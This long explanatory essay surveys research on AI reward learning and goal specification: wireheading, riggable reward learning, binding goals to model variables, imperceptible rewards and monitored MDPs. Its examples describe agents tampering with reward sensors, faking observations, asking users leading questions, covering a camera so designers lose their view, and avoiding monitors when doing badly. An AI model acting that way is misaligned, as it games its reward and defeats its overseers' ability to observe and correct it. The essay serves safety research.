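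So far the agent has had one utility function at a time. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that it should instead be uncertain about which utility function is right. In this proposal, as LessWrong's *value learning* page summarises it, the agent considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability. The value of an action is then

Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | action) × Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) × U(h)

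where h is a possible future history and U is a possible utility function. The weights P(U | h) are the ones the agent would have after that history. Dewey's agent therefore judges each future by what it would believe about its goal at that point.

The post *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that brings a customer a sandwich, either at home or at work. If the two places are equally likely to be right and a correct delivery is worth 1, going to either place is worth 0.5 by the drone's current beliefs. Phoning the customer first would not help if the drone judged the delivery by those beliefs, because either place would still be worth 0.5. If it instead used the beliefs it would have after the call, the delivery would be worth 1, so it would have a reason to phone.

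Such a goal can also give the drone a reason to ask leading questions. If the customer agrees with whatever the drone suggests, and home is nearer, the drone can ask "You're at home, aren't you?" and treat the answer as true. A drone that knew the answer was uninformative, and so left its weights unchanged, would gain nothing by asking. The danger arises when an agent uses one set of beliefs to predict its evidence and a different set to interpret it.

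#### Losing at chess on purpose

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, 2016) gives an example of this with an agent that uses its reward as evidence about the true utility function. The agent is playing chess and can either reach a neutral position or lose. One of two possible utility functions assigns −1 to losing, the other assigns it 1, and both assign 0 to the neutral position. The agent correctly believes that the first is more likely, giving it probability 2/3 and the second 1/3.

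Under these beliefs, the expected utility of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position. But it can also lose the game and set its reward sensor to show 1. Only the second utility function gives 1 to a lost game, so after seeing this reward the agent would be certain that the second function is the true one. The agent judges the loss by that later belief, which gives it a utility of 1, so it loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value such an agent gives to an action always equals the reward it expects to receive, so it is no safer than an ordinary reward-maximiser.

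Their remedy limits which actions the agent may consider. An action is allowed only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action could lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive the reward r in the state s. C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give the value r to that state. If the agent loses honestly, it should expect a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, and the two sides agree. With the sensor set to 1, B is 1 and C is still 1/3, so the action is not allowed.

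For allowed actions, the average posterior of each utility function equals its prior. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does. Their main theorem is that the value of an allowed action simplifies to

V(a) = Σ<sub>s,u</sub> B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

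The formula no longer includes the reward. The agent ranks actions by the states they lead to, using its current beliefs about the utility function, so it gains nothing by changing the evidence.

The condition is useful because the designer doesn't need a list of the actions that count as tampering. It only requires comparing two probabilities, which is possible even if nobody understands how the agent represents the world. Some tampering still satisfies the condition. For example, the agent could fix its reward at 0 in the neutral position, since both utility functions give 0 there. Everitt and Hutter expect tampering to take deliberate effort, so an agent with no reason to do it is unlikely to do it by accident.

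A more serious gap arises if the agent considers a utility function that assigns value to the displayed reward itself, because every reward the agent sees, including a fake one, will be consistent with that function. The only protection is to leave such functions out or give them a very low prior.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with ten possible utility functions and 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always show −3, or always show 3. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. The constrained agent worked out its prior over utility functions from two states known to have an accurate sensor. Under most settings, its allowed actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

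Both the theorem and the experiment cover an agent that acts once and receives one reward. In that case, a designer could get the simplified formula by leaving the reward out from the start. Everitt and Hutter point out that over many steps, an agent built that way would have a different utility function at each step and would try to avoid learning, so that its later selves would keep its current utility function. They designed the constrained agent to avoid this, but left open how to extend it to many steps.

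#### Asking the right parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act and learn over many steps. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. Whether the child is learning anything by asking depends on what the parents would say.

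| What the child believes beforehand | What asking does | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Reveals a fact that is the same whichever parent the child asks | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Gives even chances with either parent, but the choice of parent decides the career if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
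| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Lets the child pick a career by picking a parent | Riggable |

Reward learning is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's history only provides evidence about that function. It is unriggable if the agent's choice of actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn.

Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable process may choose a result that is worse according to every reward function it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 2, whatever the career. Asking the father then scores higher on both functions, with 10 rather than 8 on the banker's and 1 rather than −1 on the doctor's. The child asks the mother anyway, because the result is then scored with the banker's function, which gives 8. If the child asked the father,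 the result would be scored with the doctor's function, which gives 1.

Unriggable learning can go wrong too. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them. The agent swaps them because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

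Everitt and Hutter's condition must hold in every state the agent might reach. They ask whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average over those states. The chess example suggests that this may not be enough, since the agent there reverses its goal even though the average is unchanged.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. In the second row of the table, the matching process uses 1½ times the banker's function minus ½ times the doctor's if both parents would say "banker", the reverse if both would say "doctor", and half of each if they disagree. Once either parent says "banker", the expected reward function is exactly the banker's. The two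 processes lead to the same behaviour, so rewriting an unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one does not make it safer. Safety also depends on which facts determine the reward function.

#### Making the goal a fact to discover

In direct learning, one of two ways Everitt and colleagues describe to build uninfluenceable learning, the reward function the user intends is a latent variable, and what the user says or does is evidence about it. In the game with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and gathers them. The agent from the previous game, which planned as if its reward function would never change, had no reason to seek the user out.

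Direct learning depends on a rule for how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward function. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended function and so can't learn the rule from data. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative or accept evidence that the agent itself has tampered with.

The second method needs no such rule. The agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It has to predict what the user would have done in that case, which it can learn to do from experience if people respond consistently. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

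Both kinds of agent have a reason to gather information about their goal, and this can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. As with the look into the vault, the agent will give up a lot to learn the answer if knowing it would improve its later actions enough. It may also harm someone else to get the answer, unless its utility function counts that harm.

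### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can feed its reward function false information instead of changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of their grid game, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, the best plan is to fill all four squares with fakes and walk to the goal area.

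Faking its observations hinders the agent if it also needs them to navigate. Everitt and colleagues note that this gives it some reason to keep them accurate. If the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, that reason disappears, because the agent can falsify the reward function's input while its own observations stay accurate.

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed plan reliably does the task, the designer can reward the agent only for following that plan, so that it gains nothing from fakes. In the grid game, the agent would be rewarded for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But a designer who already knows the plan could just program it. A reward function that covered every way of succeeding would be more useful, but it is much harder to write.

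The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to make the agent's beliefs the input to the reward function. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens knows the diamond is fake, so its belief about the real diamonds doesn't change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this works if the agent also has no reason to tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. To remove any such reason, they have the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use.

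The agent's beliefs must also represent whether the task is done. Training a model solely to predict observations encourages this only if some possible observation would reveal the answer. The grid game meets this condition because the agent can remove the fakes and see the real diamonds again. The reward function must then interpret the beliefs correctly. If it treats a belief about fake diamonds as one about real diamonds, the agent can earn the reward by taping up fakes, even though its beliefs are accurate.

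## Telling the agent which variable is meant

Which variable a utility function reads depends on binding, the step in which the agent matches the designer's specification to its learned model. Binding takes a specification, S, and a model, q, and has two possible results:

bind(S, q) = a function of q's variables, or a report of failure

The function becomes u<sub>q</sub> in Hibbard's formula, so a mistake in binding affects everything the agent does afterwards.

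Binding can go wrong in three ways. The first is that the model may contain no variable that fits the specification. Suppose nobody moved the diamond while the agent was learning about the vault. The shortest program that predicts the camera images will represent the bright shape on the stand as a fixed part of the scene, like the wall behind it, and will have no variable for whether the diamond is there.

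A description may also match several variables. If the owner keeps a glass copy on a second stand at the other end of the vault, "a clear, cut stone on a stand" fits two variables in the model.

Finally, the only variable that matches the specification may be the wrong one. Suppose the specification is "whatever makes the camera show a diamond", and the model has a variable for the pattern of light reaching the lens but none for the diamond. The goal then refers to the light, and the agent has a reason to paste a photograph of a diamond over the lens.

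The agent can detect the first two failures by counting matches. It can't detect a wrong match this way, because the procedure still returns a function, as it would for a correct match. The reversed version of Hibbard's program, in which the agent meets its goal by guessing the opposite of r, had a wrong match.

### Loose and strict specifications

A designer can rule out unwanted matches by adding conditions, but each new condition may also rule out the intended variable. The table shows what happens in the vault as the specification becomes stricter.

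| Specification | What matches |
|---|---|
| It affects the camera image | The diamond, the glass copy, the light, the camera's circuits |
| It also stays the same while nobody is in the vault | The diamond, the glass copy |
| It can also scratch glass | The diamond, if the agent has learned that it scratches glass; otherwise nothing |

The philosopher David Lewis (1970) describes the same trade-off for scientific theories in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. A stronger theory is less likely to be true of several different sets of things, but more likely to be true of none. A strict specification can also match the wrong thing. For example, a burglar might have left a diamond-tipped drill in view of the camera. If the agent has seen the drill cut glass but knows nothing about the stone's hardness, only the drill meets all three conditions.

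One compromise is to accept a variable that nearly fits the specification. Lewis considers letting the terms of a slightly mistaken theory refer to whatever fits it best, provided the fit is close enough. Suppose a specification has ten conditions, and the intended variable meets each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It meets all ten with probability 0.60 and at least nine with probability 0.91, so requiring only nine reduces the chance of rejecting it from 0.40 to 0.09.

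Suppose also that the model contains a thousand unrelated variables, each of which meets any given condition half the time. On average, about one of them will meet all ten conditions, and about eleven will meet at least nine.

### Describing the variable by its role

One way to specify the variable is to describe how it relates to other things. In Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), a detective tells a story about three people, calling them X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, it is enough to identify them.

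Lewis's 1970 paper turns this into a general method for defining the new terms of a theory. The method is to write the theory as one sentence and replace each new term with a variable, which gives a formula T[x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>]. Any list of things that makes the formula true is a realisation of the theory. If there is exactly one realisation, the new terms name its members in order. If there is none, as with the theory of phlogiston, the terms name nothing. Lewis argues that they also name nothing if there are several realisations, because any choice between them would be arbitrary.

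His example of hormones is close to the designer's problem. Biologists might first describe a hormone only as the substance that certain cells release under certain conditions and that controls the speed of certain reactions. Later, chemists can find that only one compound does all this. The biologists' description picks out the right compound even though they wrote it without knowing the chemistry.

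The method can define several terms at once. In the vault, a designer could write that x is on the stand until y takes it away, and that the camera shows a bright point while x is on the stand and z is on. If exactly one set of variables in the model fits both statements, this identifies x as the diamond, y as the thief and z as the lamp.

Some words in the theory must already have a fixed meaning. Lewis assumes a large vocabulary of ordinary and scientific words that people understood before the theory. He adds that he would not be surprised if someone who tried to use only observation words found too many realisations of the theory. The designer of a learning agent is nearly as limited, because only the agent's actions and observations are sure to keep their meaning in any model it learns.

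#### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman showed how serious this difficulty can be. He was replying to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Structure here means the pattern of a relation, whatever the relation is. If you draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

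Suppose we know only that there are four things, and that some relation links one of them to each of the other three but links no other pairs. Newman points out that such a relation exists for any four things, since we can define it by listing the three pairs. If a list seems too artificial, we can name the things a, α, β and γ and use the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is trivial but real and has the right pattern. We therefore learn nothing from the description except the number of things.

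The same thing happens in a learned model if any property of its states can count as a variable. Hibbard's first environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, and so eight possible states. Marking each state "true" or "false" gives 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible variables, of which s, r and v are only three. A specification that gives the right answer for five states still leaves 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 candidates, one for each way of marking the other three states.

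An obvious reply is to restrict which properties and relations count. If the only candidates in this example are the three variables written in the program and their opposites, there are six, and the five answers leave at most one. Newman himself concludes that we must understand at least one relation directly, and suggests causal proximity, the relation between events that are next to each other in space and time.

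According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Melia and Saatsi (2006) defend a similar restriction to natural or causally significant properties. They also keep fixed the meaning of words such as "extended" that apply to both observable and unobservable things. Demopoulos (2011) replies that theories can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Designers could easily want to refer to such relations too. For example, "the diamond that belongs to the museum" depends on ownership, which is unlikely to be a basic relation in a model of light, weight and movement.

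Philosophers have also proposed ranking candidates by how short their definitions are in basic terms. This would favour "the diamond" over "the diamond until Thursday and the glass copy after that". However, the length of a definition depends on what the model treats as basic. In a model built mainly to predict images, the variable with the shortest definition may be the image.

An agent's designer can restrict the relations more easily than a philosopher can, because the designer can choose the language for the agent's models. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* proposes a language in which causes and categories are easy to find. For example, a procedure can look up the causes of an image in a dynamic Bayesian network, but there is no general way to do this in an arbitrary program. Such a restricted language can still describe almost any environment.

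The proposal's weakness is that the best network might work by simulating another program. The network's own variables would then describe a simulated computer, and the diamond would be represented only in the program running on that computer.

### Describing the variable by its place in a chain of causes

A designer can also specify the variable by its causal position, as "whatever causes the camera to show a diamond". This is a special case of specifying a variable by its role, with the relation fixed in advance as causation. The designer must know which sensors the agent has and be able to recognise causes in the model, but doesn't need to know anything about carbon or hardness.

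An image has many causes, so "the cause of this image" is ambiguous. It could refer to the diamond, the light it reflects onto the camera's sensor, the signal the circuits make from that light, or an earlier cause such as the guard who put the diamond on its stand. The agent can satisfy a goal that refers to the light by putting a photograph in front of the camera, and one that refers to the signal by sending a recording down the wire.

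Philosophers face the same difficulty with perception. According to causal theories of perception, seeing a tree involves having an experience that the tree causes. But the light from the tree and the activity in the viewer's retina also cause the experience, and the viewer sees neither. A common answer appeals to constancy. As a person walks around a tree, the light and the retinal activity keep changing, but the person still sees one unchanging tree.

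In the vault example, this suggests asking for the variable that causes the image and keeps its value when the lighting and the camera's settings change. The diamond passes this test, unlike the light and the signal. However, the test is only useful if the agent has experienced such changes, and a cardboard picture of a diamond on the stand would also pass it.

#### The common cause of several sensors

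Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a scale under the stand, narrows the choice further. The diamond affects both the image and the weight, while the light and the camera's circuits affect only the image, so the designer can specify the diamond as the common cause of the two readings. Russell's theory, as Newman reports it, contains an early version of this idea. When several people look at an object from different directions, their experiences fit together by the laws of perspective around a single centre, and Russell takes the object to be at that centre.

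Sensor readings often have more than one common cause. If the camera and the scale share a power supply, a power cut affects both. If their signals pass through the same computer, the computer is also a common cause, and it is nearer to the readings than the diamond is. Asking for the nearest common cause would select the computer, and asking for a more distant one might select the guard.

If a glass copy weighs the same as the diamond and produces the same sensor readings, the model may have a single variable for both, "a clear stone of this weight". The goal will then apply to a wider category than the designer meant, and the agent will have no reason to prevent a thief from swapping the diamond for the copy.

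*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection applies to every causal theory of perception. The objection also limits how well a designer can specify a variable with a description like "the cause of the image". This description singles something out only if "cause" already has a definite meaning in the model. If the designer lets any relation with the right pattern count as causation, almost any variable could qualify.

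Even with a definite meaning, the phrase may refer to something unexpected. Arbital describes a problem it calls "Christiano's hack", which arises when an agent is advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. The superintelligences could run so many simulations of agents like it that a simulation becomes the most probable cause of its observations. They could then decide what its goal refers to.

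Yudkowsky proposes testing such methods on an agent that has a causal model and can learn goals at any level of it, including goals about its own sensory data. The agent should also be able to fool its own senses or make fake objects. A method passes if the agent still learns the goal about the real object and pursues only that goal.

### Giving labelled examples

A designer who can't describe the variable may still be able to give examples of it. They don't need a theory of diamonds, but they do need correct labels and a sample that includes the distinctions that matter. If the sample contains no glass copies of diamonds, the labels fit both "diamond" and "clear stone".

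A label also depends on the process that produces it. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a setup in which one person places objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry on a pedestal. The labels are meant to teach the AI about strawberries, but they also fit "things that make this person believe there is a strawberry" and "things that cause the button to be pressed". A plastic strawberry could fit the first description, and a small robot that presses the button could fit the second.

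The wrong concepts fit the labels better than the right one. If the person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when only a scarf is on the pedestal, the resulting label is wrong if the concept is "strawberry" but correct if it is "button press". The closer a concept is to the label in the chain of causes, the more of these accidental labels it fits.

A preference for simple concepts gives only limited protection. Suppose that 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, and that the strawberry hypothesis includes an error rate of 1 per cent. It then gives this exact pattern of labels a probability of 0.99<sup>990</sup> × 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or about 2<sup>−81</sup>. A hypothesis about the button that predicts every label gives the pattern a probability of 1. Under the scoring rule that Hibbard's agent uses for its models, the strawberry hypothesis scores higher only if its description is at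 least 81 bits shorter. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the required difference grows to about 808 bits, so collecting more data makes the problem worse.

The AI can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it presses the button itself with nothing on the pedestal, it gets a positive label, which supports the hypothesis about the button.

Arbital discusses several remedies. The AI could stay close to the labelled examples, for instance by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe cases to people and ask which they meant, without trying the cases out. Or the learning method could forbid any concept that depends on the model of the person with the button. But a complicated enough description of the object on the pedestal might include, in effect, a description of what would fool that person, so the method would also have to limit the concept's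 complexity.

#### Guarantees outside the sample

In the hardest cases, people can't supply the label because they can't tell whether the diamond is there. Automated ontology identification is a procedure that would extend a human concept to such cases. It starts with a trained predictor and examples from an "easy set", in which people can always answer correctly. In the vault, this set might be every plan that uses only one of the vault's mechanisms. The procedure returns a rule for answering further questions from the predictor's internal calculations.

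The rule should be both conservative and helpful. A conservative rule never answers "yes, the diamond is there" when the diamond is gone, although it may answer "no" when the diamond is there. A helpful rule answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, because a rule that always answers "no" is conservative and a rule that always answers "yes" is helpful.

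A low average error rate would not be enough, because an agent searches for plans that get a "yes". If the rule gives a wrong "yes" to one plan in a million, an agent that examines a billion plans will find about a thousand of these errors. A wrong "yes" is also worse than a wrong "no", because it may lead the agent to carry out a bad plan rather than just miss a good one.

There is an argument that no procedure can guarantee both conditions from a limited set of examples. If the rule is conservative, its new "yes" answers must be correct, so they can be added to the examples. The procedure can then run again on the larger set, with a new predictor if necessary, and the new rule must answer "yes" in at least one further case. As long as suitable predictors are available, the process can stop only when the rule answers every case correctly. A finite set of easy examples would then have produced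 a rule that could apply the concept in any situation.

This seems too good to be true, because how to extend a concept often depends on what people want it for. If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would still work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Examples of ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show why the change matters for the dog but not the diamond. A procedure for deciding when to stop extending a concept would need that same information.

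The argument is not a proof, and it relies heavily on the assumption that a suitable predictor is available at every stage. This assumption becomes less plausible as it covers more strange cases. A critic can also accept that some cases have no clear answer and have the rule reject them. The agent could then choose plans that leave the diamond unambiguously in the vault. Many of the cases that worry designers, such as a hidden theft, do have a clear answer, but people can't see it.

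These objections seem right, but the guarantee is still demanding. A conservative rule has to reject every case in which the concept breaks down, including cases its designers never imagined. A probabilistic guarantee also weakens with repetition. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a wrong answer, the chance of a hundred rounds without one is 37 per cent.

### When nothing matches, or several things do

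Designers have to choose what an agent should do when it can't bind its goal to a single variable. If its utility function then returns the same number for every outcome, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, even a harmless action to a harmful one.

Suppose the diamond and the glass copy both match, and the agent considers them equally likely to be what the designer meant. Each stone stays in the vault with probability 0.9 if the agent guards it and 0.5 if not, and the agent can guard only one.

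**Stopping** leaves both stones unguarded, so the diamond stays with probability 0.5. This is reasonable if a mistaken action could do great harm, but it makes the agent useless and may itself be dangerous in the middle of a task.

**Learning more** is one of the options Hibbard gives for an agent that finds no match. It may work, because a better model may contain the missing variable. It can also rule out a candidate that doesn't meet the specification, for example if the agent sees someone fail to scratch glass with the copy. But if both candidates meet the specification, watching the vault won't reveal which one the designer meant. The diamond may also disappear while the agent is learning.

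**Spreading utility over the candidates** means weighting each one by its probability, as Dewey's agent does with its possible utility functions. Guarding either stone then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. This is better than stopping, but the agent is indifferent between the stones, so it may guard the glass.

The method also gives the agent a reason to satisfy wrong candidates whenever doing so barely lowers the utility of the others. Suppose the candidates are the diamond and the camera image, and the agent has time both to guard the diamond and to cover the lens. Covering the lens raises the image's utility from 0.892 to 1 and leaves the diamond's at 0.9. The agent will therefore cover the lens even if it assigns the image only a 1 in 1,000 probability of being the intended variable, and its designers will lose their view of the vault.

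The problem gets worse if utility depends on quantity. If an agent can buy either one diamond or a thousand glass copies, and it assigns a 1 per cent chance that "clear stones" was the intended category, the copies have an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while the diamond has an expected utility of 1.

**Asking** would tell the agent which stone to guard, raising the expected utility in the two-stone example to 0.9, minus any utility lost by asking. Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than pursuing a weighted mixture, especially when the candidates call for different plans. The answer is only useful if the agent doesn't influence it, and the drone that asked its customer leading questions showed how an agent might come to influence it.

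To ask its programmers, the agent has to find them in its model, which is another binding problem. Arbital suggests identifying them by their causal role, as the agents that caused the AI's code. A commenter on the article doubts that this is a separate difficulty, because whatever method the agent used to learn what "programmer" refers to should keep working as its beliefs change. The designers could avoid the search by taking the answer from a fixed input, such as a particular keyboard. But the answer would then be an observation, and an agent that could reach the keyboard could type the answer itself.

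## Learning when success gives no signal

An agent that has bound its goal to the right variable still has to learn which actions achieve that goal. A chess program receives the result at the end of each game. But in an example from Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), someone in Dominica who donates money to fight malaria in Africa may never see whether the donation saved a life.

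In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over many steps. Usually it sees the reward at every step. In Kosoy's version, reward is a function of the environment's hidden state, so the agent may earn it without ever seeing it. Reward at each step counts γ times as much as reward at the step before, where γ is a constant less than 1. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans.

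Learning theorists judge such an agent by its regret, which is the expected utility of an ideal agent that knows from the start how the environment works, minus the learner's expected utility. Bayesian regret averages this difference over the possible environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. Every learner makes some early mistakes, but if it eventually works out what to do, its regret per step shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. An environment is learnable if some agent can achieve this.

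When rewards are visible, the usual obstacle to learning is a trap, a mistake the agent can't undo. Kosoy shows that when rewards are hidden, learning can be impossible even if there are no traps and the agent knows the reward function.

### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy's first example has two buttons, plus and minus, and three states: an initial state with a reward of ½, a good one with a reward of 1, and a bad one with a reward of 0. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one. Under the other, the buttons are reversed. The agent receives the same observation whatever it does, so if it begins by thinking the hypotheses equally likely, it will always think so.

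Let γ be 0.9. Whichever buttons the learner presses, its expected reward is ½ at every step, for a discounted total of 5. An agent that knew which button was which would get ½ at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9.5. The regret is 4.5, and more experience does not reduce it.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as Hibbard's formula for u(h) does, gives the agent a reward it can always calculate but does not avoid the problem. Here the expected value is ½ at every step, so the learner's expected utility is still 5, but the ideal agent's falls to 5 as well. The ideal agent knows which button to press, but the new reward is calculated as if it did not.

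| Reward used | Learner | Agent that knows the buttons | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden reward | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Its expected value given the history | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The replacement doesn't change which actions are best for the learner. But it makes regret useless as a measure of learning, since an agent can have zero regret while reaching the good state only half the time. Kosoy adds that the new reward function is more complicated than the old one, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation.

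### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

The good and bad states in this example differ only in their labels and rewards. Kosoy compares valuing one over the other to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effects. She addresses this in three steps by allowing only rewards that depend on observable consequences.

The first step is to define a state by what it implies for future experiments. An instrumental state gives the probability of every sequence of observations for every course of action the agent could take from now on. If two states give the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. All the states in the two-button example merge into one, so a reward defined on instrumental states can't express the goal of reaching the good state.

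The second step is to require the reward function to be affine, meaning that the reward of a random mixture of states is the average of their rewards. Expected utility normally treats lotteries this way, but here two different mixtures can be the same instrumental state, in which case their average rewards must be equal.

Suppose an agent can test a stone by burning it or by crushing it, and either test destroys the stone. One box holds a stone that is equally likely to be one that would pass both tests or one that would pass neither. A second box holds a stone that would pass exactly one test, equally likely to be either. Whichever box and test the agent picks, the stone passes with probability ½, so the boxes are in the same instrumental state and must have the same average reward. A reward of 1 for stones that would pass both tests and 0 for all others is not allowed, because it averages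 ½ for the first box and 0 for the second. A reward of ½ for each test the stone would pass is allowed, because it averages ½ for both boxes.

Finally, the function must be continuous, meaning the agent can approximate the reward as closely as it likes from what would happen over a limited number of steps.

Kosoy proves that every reward function of this kind has an experiment that estimates it without bias. The experiment ends with probability 1, and a scoring rule turns its result into a number whose average is the reward of the state in which the experiment began. For the stones, the agent can toss a coin to choose a test, then score 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average score is 1 for a stone that would pass both tests, ½ for one that would pass only one, and 0 for one that would pass neither. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, with any bounded scoring rule, defines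 a reward function of this kind.

The score from a single run can still be far from the true reward. In Kosoy's proof the reward lies between 0 and 1, but scores can range from −2 to 2. The experiment may also ruin the state it measures. She illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside move manipulators that can bend scrap metal, while mice run around inside and cause damage. The agent hears sounds that hint at what is happening. It can also open a shutter to look in, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruins whatever the agent has made.

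The agent can learn by trying the levers and occasionally opening the shutter to check. But to have paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it gets nearly all its reward without observing it.

### A limit on regret

Kosoy's regret bound covers a simpler case, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know its reward. In her example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see every ball and bin, but until it weighs some, it doesn't know which colour is heavier and so can't tell whether the balls are sorted correctly.

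In this setting, Kosoy proves that an agent exists whose regret per step falls to zero as γ approaches 1. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound on this regret is proportional to the cube root of 1 − γ, so it falls about tenfold when the agent looks 1,000 times further ahead. When rewards are visible, the corresponding bound is proportional to the square root of 1 − γ and would fall about 32-fold.

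The bound is higher if the estimating experiment takes longer, if the set of possible reward functions is more complicated, or if the agent can lose more by being in a bad state. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed limit on the experiment's expected length, and no traps. It describes only what happens as γ approaches 1. Kosoy warns that a second term, which depends on how complicated the environment's dynamics could be, may be large in realistic models. The proof also doesn't cover the shuttered box, where the state itself is hidden.

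### What the restriction rules out

Some reasonable goals don't fit these rewards. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. The simplest way to represent the robot's destruction is with a special observation that it receives at every step afterwards. The robot's observations after its destruction are then the same whether or not the person survives. These futures are one instrumental state with one reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't.

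Kosoy considers letting the destroyed robot continue as a "ghost" that observes the world but can't affect it, and calls this a very fragile solution. The designer could instead allow different rewards for futures that look the same, which gives up any guarantee that the agent will learn. She finds it more promising to add an external advisor who knows which irreversible actions are worthwhile. She expects a regret bound to be possible for that case but doesn't prove one.

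The restriction also affects ordinary planning problems. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) study models that represent the current state by probabilities of future observations instead of latent variables. They prove that such a model can express a hidden-state reward exactly, as a linear function of those probabilities, only if the reward is a weighted sum of the outcomes of possible tests. Of 63 standard problems, 8 fail this condition.

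In one of these, an agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end of a corridor and another for dropping it at the other end. Carrying a load doesn't affect any future observation, so the model can't distinguish a loaded agent from an unloaded one. The closest linear approximation gives half the reward for being at either end, loaded or not, so the best plan under it is to go to one end and stay there. On the original task, this plan earned 0.6 on average, compared with 4.5 for the correct plan and 1.2 for random movement.

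Kosoy also defines a wider class of rewards that can depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. This class can handle the corridor, because an agent that remembers where it has been knows whether it is carrying a load. But an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again. The class is also so wide that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function in it.

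A reward defined on instrumental states applies to whatever model the agent learns, because every model predicts observations. Kosoy leaves open how a designer who can state a goal only in terms of one particular model should turn it into such a reward.

### Rewards that are visible some of the time

In many practical cases, the agent sees its reward only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad.

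Their framework divides the agent's situation into an environment and a monitor. The environment produces a reward at every step. The monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards, determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. For example, the agent may have to go near a sensor or pay someone to watch before it can see the reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the environment's reward plus the monitor's, including the rewards it doesn't see.

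An agent that treats an unseen reward as zero will avoid being monitored when it does badly. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask to be monitored without penalty. A round trip between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C gives −1 and +1, for a total of 0. If the agent asks to be monitored only on the move that gives +2, it counts the −10 as zero, and the trip between A and B seems to be worth 2.

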